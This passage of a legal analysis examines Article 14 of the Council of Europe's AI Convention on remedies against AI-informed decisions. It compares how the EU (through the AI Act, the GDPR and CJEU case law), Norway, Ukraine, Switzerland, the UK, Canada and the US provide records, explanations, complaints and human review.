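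The treaty does not name the competent authorities. According to paragraph 100 of the explanatory report, they may include the oversight mechanism "referred to in Article 25". In the final text, Article 25 concerns international cooperation and the oversight mechanism is in Article 26. The error probably comes from an earlier draft, since Stoyanova's references show that oversight was Article 25 in the draft of July 2023 and moved to Article 26 that December. The French commentary contains the same mistake.

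The words "may include" matter more than the wrong number, because a Party need not let its oversight mechanism hear complaints. It must only have an independent and impartial mechanism with the powers, expertise and resources for its task. Stoyanova criticises the missing link between Article 26 and the remedies chapter, and contrasts the AI treaty with Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty, under which supervisory authorities can rule on violations and impose sanctions. The first draft of the AI treaty, from June 2022, provided for national authorities whose procedures could lead to a ban on a system.

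The drafters answer that every Party already has bodies that protect human rights in various sectors, and that it should review and adapt these before creating new ones. This is sensible for states with strong regulators, but it can split a single grievance among several bodies. The claimant in the benefits example might go to an appeal tribunal to restore her payments, to a data protection authority to correct her records, and to an equality body to complain of discrimination. Article 26 requires Parties to help multiple oversight bodies cooperate "where practicable", but it does not require anyone to tell her which body to approach first.

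The authority's duty in handling a complaint depends partly on the language version, since the French *former un recours* implies a ruling more strongly than the English "lodge a complaint". The French wording was already in the text that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature. The better reading is that the authority must examine the complaint and respond, because this satisfies both versions. It also fits the aim of supporting paragraph 1, since an unanswered complaint does not help anyone obtain an effective remedy. However, the word *recours* does not guarantee review by a judge, because in French administrative law a *recours gracieux* is a request that the authority reconsider its own decision.

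### Complaints by organisations

Article 14 gives the possibility of complaint to "persons concerned" and does not mention organisations. The explanatory report adds that effective redress may, "in some situations", include complaints by public interest organisations, in accordance with national law. The report cannot create a duty, so a Party that allows only individuals to complain does not breach the article for that reason alone.

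The SyRI case shows what a Party would lose by not letting organisations complain. The claimants were a coalition of civil society groups and two writers, joined by a trade union federation. People who were the subject of risk reports were poorly placed to sue, because most had no reason to know that the reports existed. Organisations can also gather evidence across many cases and pay for experts. The drafters left the matter to national law, where rules on who may bring a case vary widely, and a uniform right for organisations would have changed court procedure in some states. This helps explain why Article 14 does not include such a right, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of even a duty to consider complaints from organisations.

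### States report, individuals cannot complain

The Convention creates no international body to which an individual can complain. Someone in a Council of Europe state can apply to the European Court of Human Rights, but only for a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights. If her government ignores Article 14(2) without breaching the European Convention, she can seek a remedy only within her own country. Under Article 29, even a dispute between two Parties goes to negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

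The treaty creates a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives. Under Article 23, it can identify problems, hold public hearings and make recommendations on interpretation. The drafters expect it to suggest meanings for the treaty's legal terms. These suggestions are not binding, but Parties should take them into account in good faith. The Conference could therefore recommend a common definition of "substantially informed" to reduce the differences between states. A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly pointed to such interpretation, along with reporting and peer pressure, when it examined the draft treaty. Stoyanova is more cautious. She writes that Article 23 gives the Conference no express mandate to supervise, but accepts that making recommendations arguably involves some oversight.

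The Conference has no fixed schedule. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes it when necessary, or when a majority of Parties or the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's governing body, asks for a meeting. Under Article 24, states will send the Conference a first report and then further reports periodically. The article does not require figures on how many people complained or how their complaints ended, but the Conference sets the format of the reports and could ask for these figures.

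## How the European Union and other signatories give effect to Article 14

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories of the Convention and one ratification, by the European Union. The European Parliament had consented in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its Legislative Observatory. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May at a meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

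The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) explains that the treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. For example, if the last required ratification came on 10 February 2027, the treaty would take effect on 1 June 2027. Until the Convention is in force, Article 14 does not bind anyone, including the EU.

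The EU's ratification counts towards the five needed for the convention to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. Its 27 countries are members, but they do not plan to ratify separately. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), adopted by the EU governments, states that "only the Union should become a party". The three ratifications must therefore come from the other 19 members, 15 of which have signed.

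Under the plan's one exception, the Commission should propose that EU countries join as well if the EU cannot get the 27 votes it wants in the Conference of the Parties. But the Conference will adopt its voting rules only after the treaty has entered into force, so this fallback cannot supply the missing ratifications.

### The EU relies on laws it already has

The Council of the European Union decided that the EU would implement the Convention "exclusively through" the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the providers that develop AI systems and the deployers that use them. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, including those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and asylum. The other relevant laws include those on data protection, discrimination and defective products.

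The European Commission argued that the AI Act already contains measures on record-keeping, disclosure, complaints and access to information that correspond to those in the Convention. The Council was more cautious, finding that the two texts "coincide to a large extent". Neither statement establishes whether EU law covers everything in Article 14.

The EU relies on existing remedies to give effect to paragraph 1. The AI Act's *Recital 170*, reproduced on the European Commission's website, states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights AI systems affect. The legislators assert this without citing any survey of how such remedies work in practice.

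What paragraph 1 requires of the EU is also unclear, because it requires remedies only to the extent that a Party's international obligations do. The EU has joined the UN disability convention, but neither the European Convention on Human Rights nor the Covenant. Its own Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy before a tribunal, but a strict reader could call the Charter internal law rather than an international obligation. The European Commission, however, includes the Charter among the instruments that the treaty is meant to protect. The point probably matters little to individuals, because all 27 EU countries have ratified the European Convention and must provide remedies under it anyway.

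The EU also had to declare how it would treat companies, and it undertook to apply Chapters II to VI, which include Article 14, to private actors that market or use AI systems in the EU. The job applicant rejected by a warehouse company's ranking tool would therefore benefit from Article 14 in an EU country. However, the EU said it would do this "through the implementation of" the AI Act, adding only that other EU law "may also apply". It is unclear what this commitment adds when the AI Act imposes no relevant duty on a company.

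The table matches the parts of Article 14(2) to the main EU rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law.

| Article 14(2) | EU rule | Applies from | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Records | AI Act, Articles 11, 12 and 26 | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems | High-risk systems only |
| (a) Access for authorised bodies | AI Act, Article 77 | 2 August 2026 | Requests go through another authority |
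| (b) Information to contest a decision | AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Annex III systems only |
| (b) Information to contest a decision | GDPR, Article 15 | May 2018 | Mainly fully automated decisions |
| (c) Complaint | AI Act, Article 85 | 2 August 2026 | No right to a ruling |
| (c) Complaint | GDPR, Article 77 | May 2018 | Data protection issues only |

### Records, and who can get them

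The Convention does not specify who must keep records when an agency buys its software, but the AI Act gives duties to both the provider and the agency as deployer. Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market. Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

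Six months may be too short a time to keep logs. Suppose an agency stops a woman's benefits in January and rejects her internal appeal in August. By the time she reaches a court, the agency may have lawfully deleted the logs from January, unless another law requires it to keep them longer.

EU law goes further than the Convention in requiring notice. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them. At least for the purposes listed in Annex III, this resolves Stoyanova's objection that Article 14 imposes no clear duty to disclose that a system was used.

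These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, postponed them. As ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows, they now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. They start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry body Leaseurope.

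The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, attributes the heavier than expected burden on companies to delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. These are real obstacles, since providers cannot easily follow unfinished standards. But the delay leaves people without the promised records and notices for another 16 months. If the Convention entered into force before December 2027, the EU would owe documentation under Article 14 before the AI Act required anyone to produce it.

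Article 77 of the AI Act gives public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, access to the records. Before the Omnibus, an equality body could request documentation itself and only had to inform the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the AI Act. Now it must ask that regulator, which obtains the material from the provider or deployer "where necessary and without undue delay". The old and new wordings are both on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* page.

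An extra step can cause delay, and the equality body now depends on a regulator with other priorities. But the new wording covers information as well as documents, is no longer confined to Annex III systems, and obliges the regulator to grant access when the conditions are met. If the records do not show whether someone broke fundamental rights law, the equality body can still ask the regulator to organise tests of a high-risk system.

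A human rights institution qualifies only if national legislation gives it supervisory or enforcement powers, according to the Austrian government's *Artificial Intelligence* page on Digital Austria. In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, Ireland's human rights commission (IHREC) sought changes so that such institutions could "promptly and effectively obtain, understand and use" the documentation. It also criticised the Omnibus proposal for lacking an adequate impact assessment.

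Article 77 gives affected people no right to see the records, and the bodies that obtain them must keep them confidential. An equality body might learn that a hiring tool gives mothers lower scores and still be unable to share the file with the rejected applicant.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act is the closest EU counterpart to Article 14(2)(b). The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, lets a person ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Four conditions apply:

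- The system is a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one used for critical infrastructure.
- The deployer based the decision on the system's output.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.
- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The last condition is easy to meet, because the person affected need not prove the harm. The first is the most restrictive. Annex III covers a public benefits system but not software that a private landlord uses to screen tenants. Even a system used for a listed purpose can fall outside the high-risk category if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk. The provider must document that assessment and a national authority can request it, but the person affected has no similar right.

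Article 86 also gives her too little information to contest the use of the system itself, because it entitles her to an explanation of one decision but not to the system's overall error rates.

The application dates create another difficulty. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A deployer could argue that no such system is legally high-risk until then, so nobody can demand an explanation. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, and that the legislators chose not to postpone Article 86. The claimant's reading gives the earlier date some purpose, but the deployer's fits the ordinary meaning of "high-risk AI system" in the AI Act.

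For now, data protection law offers the safer route. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The credit agency, citing trade secrecy, would not properly explain the rating.

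The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. An agency could say that she would have passed with two more years at the same address. Such an explanation is close to what Article 14(2)(b) requires, since it shows her which fact to dispute.

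On trade secrets, the Court required the company to submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which would decide how much the woman could see. National law could not impose a general rule excluding access to trade secrets. The judgment therefore gives EU countries a practical way to apply the compromise between secrecy and disclosure that Article 14(2)(a) suggests.

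The GDPR route is weak because it focuses on fully automated decisions. The Court widened this route in an earlier case, *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) of December 2023, holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. That test resembles the Convention's phrase "substantially informed" and could guide the phrase's interpretation in the EU. But the test probably does not cover every case the Convention does, because an official can give real weight to a score without drawing strongly on it.

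Each of the two EU rights covers some cases that the other does not. Article 86 can apply to decisions made by a human, while the GDPR can apply to systems outside Annex III. But suppose a landlord weighs a tenant's screening score against a reference from a previous landlord and turns her down. Annex III does not cover the software, and the decision was not fully automated. She can still request a copy of her personal data, but neither right clearly entitles her to an explanation of the score. Article 14(2)(b) would cover her if the score substantially informed the refusal.

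Before the AI Act's adoption, a contributor to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questioned how much the new right to explanation added to the GDPR but concluded that it could still be useful. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), insists that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 14(2)(b) has the same purpose, so a court reading Article 86 in light of the Convention would have good reason to agree.

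### Complaints without an answer

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority. The complainant need not be affected by the system. This right is broader than the one in Article 14(2)(c) of the Convention, which covers only "persons concerned".

Under *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, as published by RGPD, the authority must take complaints "into account" in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures. The article does not entitle the complainant to a decision, or even a reply. That might satisfy the English version of Article 14(2)(c), but it fits badly with the stronger French term *recours*.

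The authorities have strong powers. They can inspect documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's page *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. The Commission calls individual complaints "an essential contribution" to enforcement, but they mainly alert regulators to possible problems. A regulator might order an agency to fix its scoring system without restoring any claimant's payments.

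Some complaints will concern systems that only the European Commission's AI Office can supervise, such as those built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act, and the European Parliament and Council expect the Office to tell that authority within four months what it intends to do or why it will not act. Article 85 does not entitle the person who complained to see this answer.

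The GDPR gives complainants more rights. A data protection authority must investigate a complaint to the extent appropriate and inform the complainant of the outcome. The complainant can go to court if the authority fails to deal with the complaint or gives no update for three months. Since decisions about individuals almost always involve personal data, this procedure is probably the EU's strongest basis for claiming that it satisfies Article 14(2)(c). However, the authority can rule only on data protection, so a complainant who alleges discrimination may have to bring that part of the case elsewhere.

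### Compensation and the withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier to sue for harm caused by AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output, unless the defendant proved otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it.

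A new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product and lets courts order the disclosure of evidence. It provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but does not cover discrimination or invasion of privacy as such, which are the violations most likely to arise from scoring and ranking people.

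The withdrawal does not breach Article 14, which prescribes no rules on liability. The job applicant still has some help, since EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she shows facts that suggest discrimination. But it is hard for her to get those facts from a company that keeps its ranking model secret. The proposed power to order disclosure could have helped her if she sued for damages.

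### Norway, Ukraine and the undeclared majority

Besides the EU, only two signatories had made a declaration on private actors by October 2026, according to the Dutch treaty database. One of them, Norway, declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, but unlike the EU it did not tie the promise to a particular law. Norway already applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area, so the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment matters there too.

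Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and did not specify them. A Ukrainian rejected by a private employer's hiring tool would therefore have no direct claim to the measures in Article 14(2). Ukraine also excluded the territory occupied by Russia until it regains full control there. The other 18 signatories can wait until ratification to choose, so it remains open whether Article 14 will cover private companies in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Canada.

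### National rules on appeal and human review

The negotiators removed the right to human review from the treaty, but several signatories provide for it in their own laws. Switzerland's data protection law, for example, lets people request human review of certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the Swiss government decided to ratify the Convention and ordered a draft law for consultation by the end of 2026, covering transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. Those subjects overlap with Article 14(2), but the government did not specify in its decision how the law would address each of that provision's points.

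The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier for organisations to take significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. Organisations that do so must tell people about the decisions and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply to companies as well as public bodies and match Article 14(2)(b) quite well for fully automated decisions. They do not help someone whose caseworker seriously considered a misleading score, even though that score may have "substantially informed" the decision.

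Canada deals with this through internal government policy. The Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, first issued in 2019, covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or assist the officials who do. It therefore applies when a caseworker makes a decision with a system's help, which the British safeguards do not cover. Departments must explain decisions to the people affected and tell them what recourse they have. However, the directive only refers people to existing appeals, and it does not bind provinces or private companies. A federal bill that would have regulated high-impact private systems lapsed in January 2025.

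In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office directed federal agencies to offer people affected by "high-impact" AI a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety, a higher threshold than Article 14's "substantially informed". The memorandum replaced one from March 2024 that had also required agencies to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision. The 2025 list of minimum practices omits that requirement, so people entitled to human review might never learn that they have a reason to request it.
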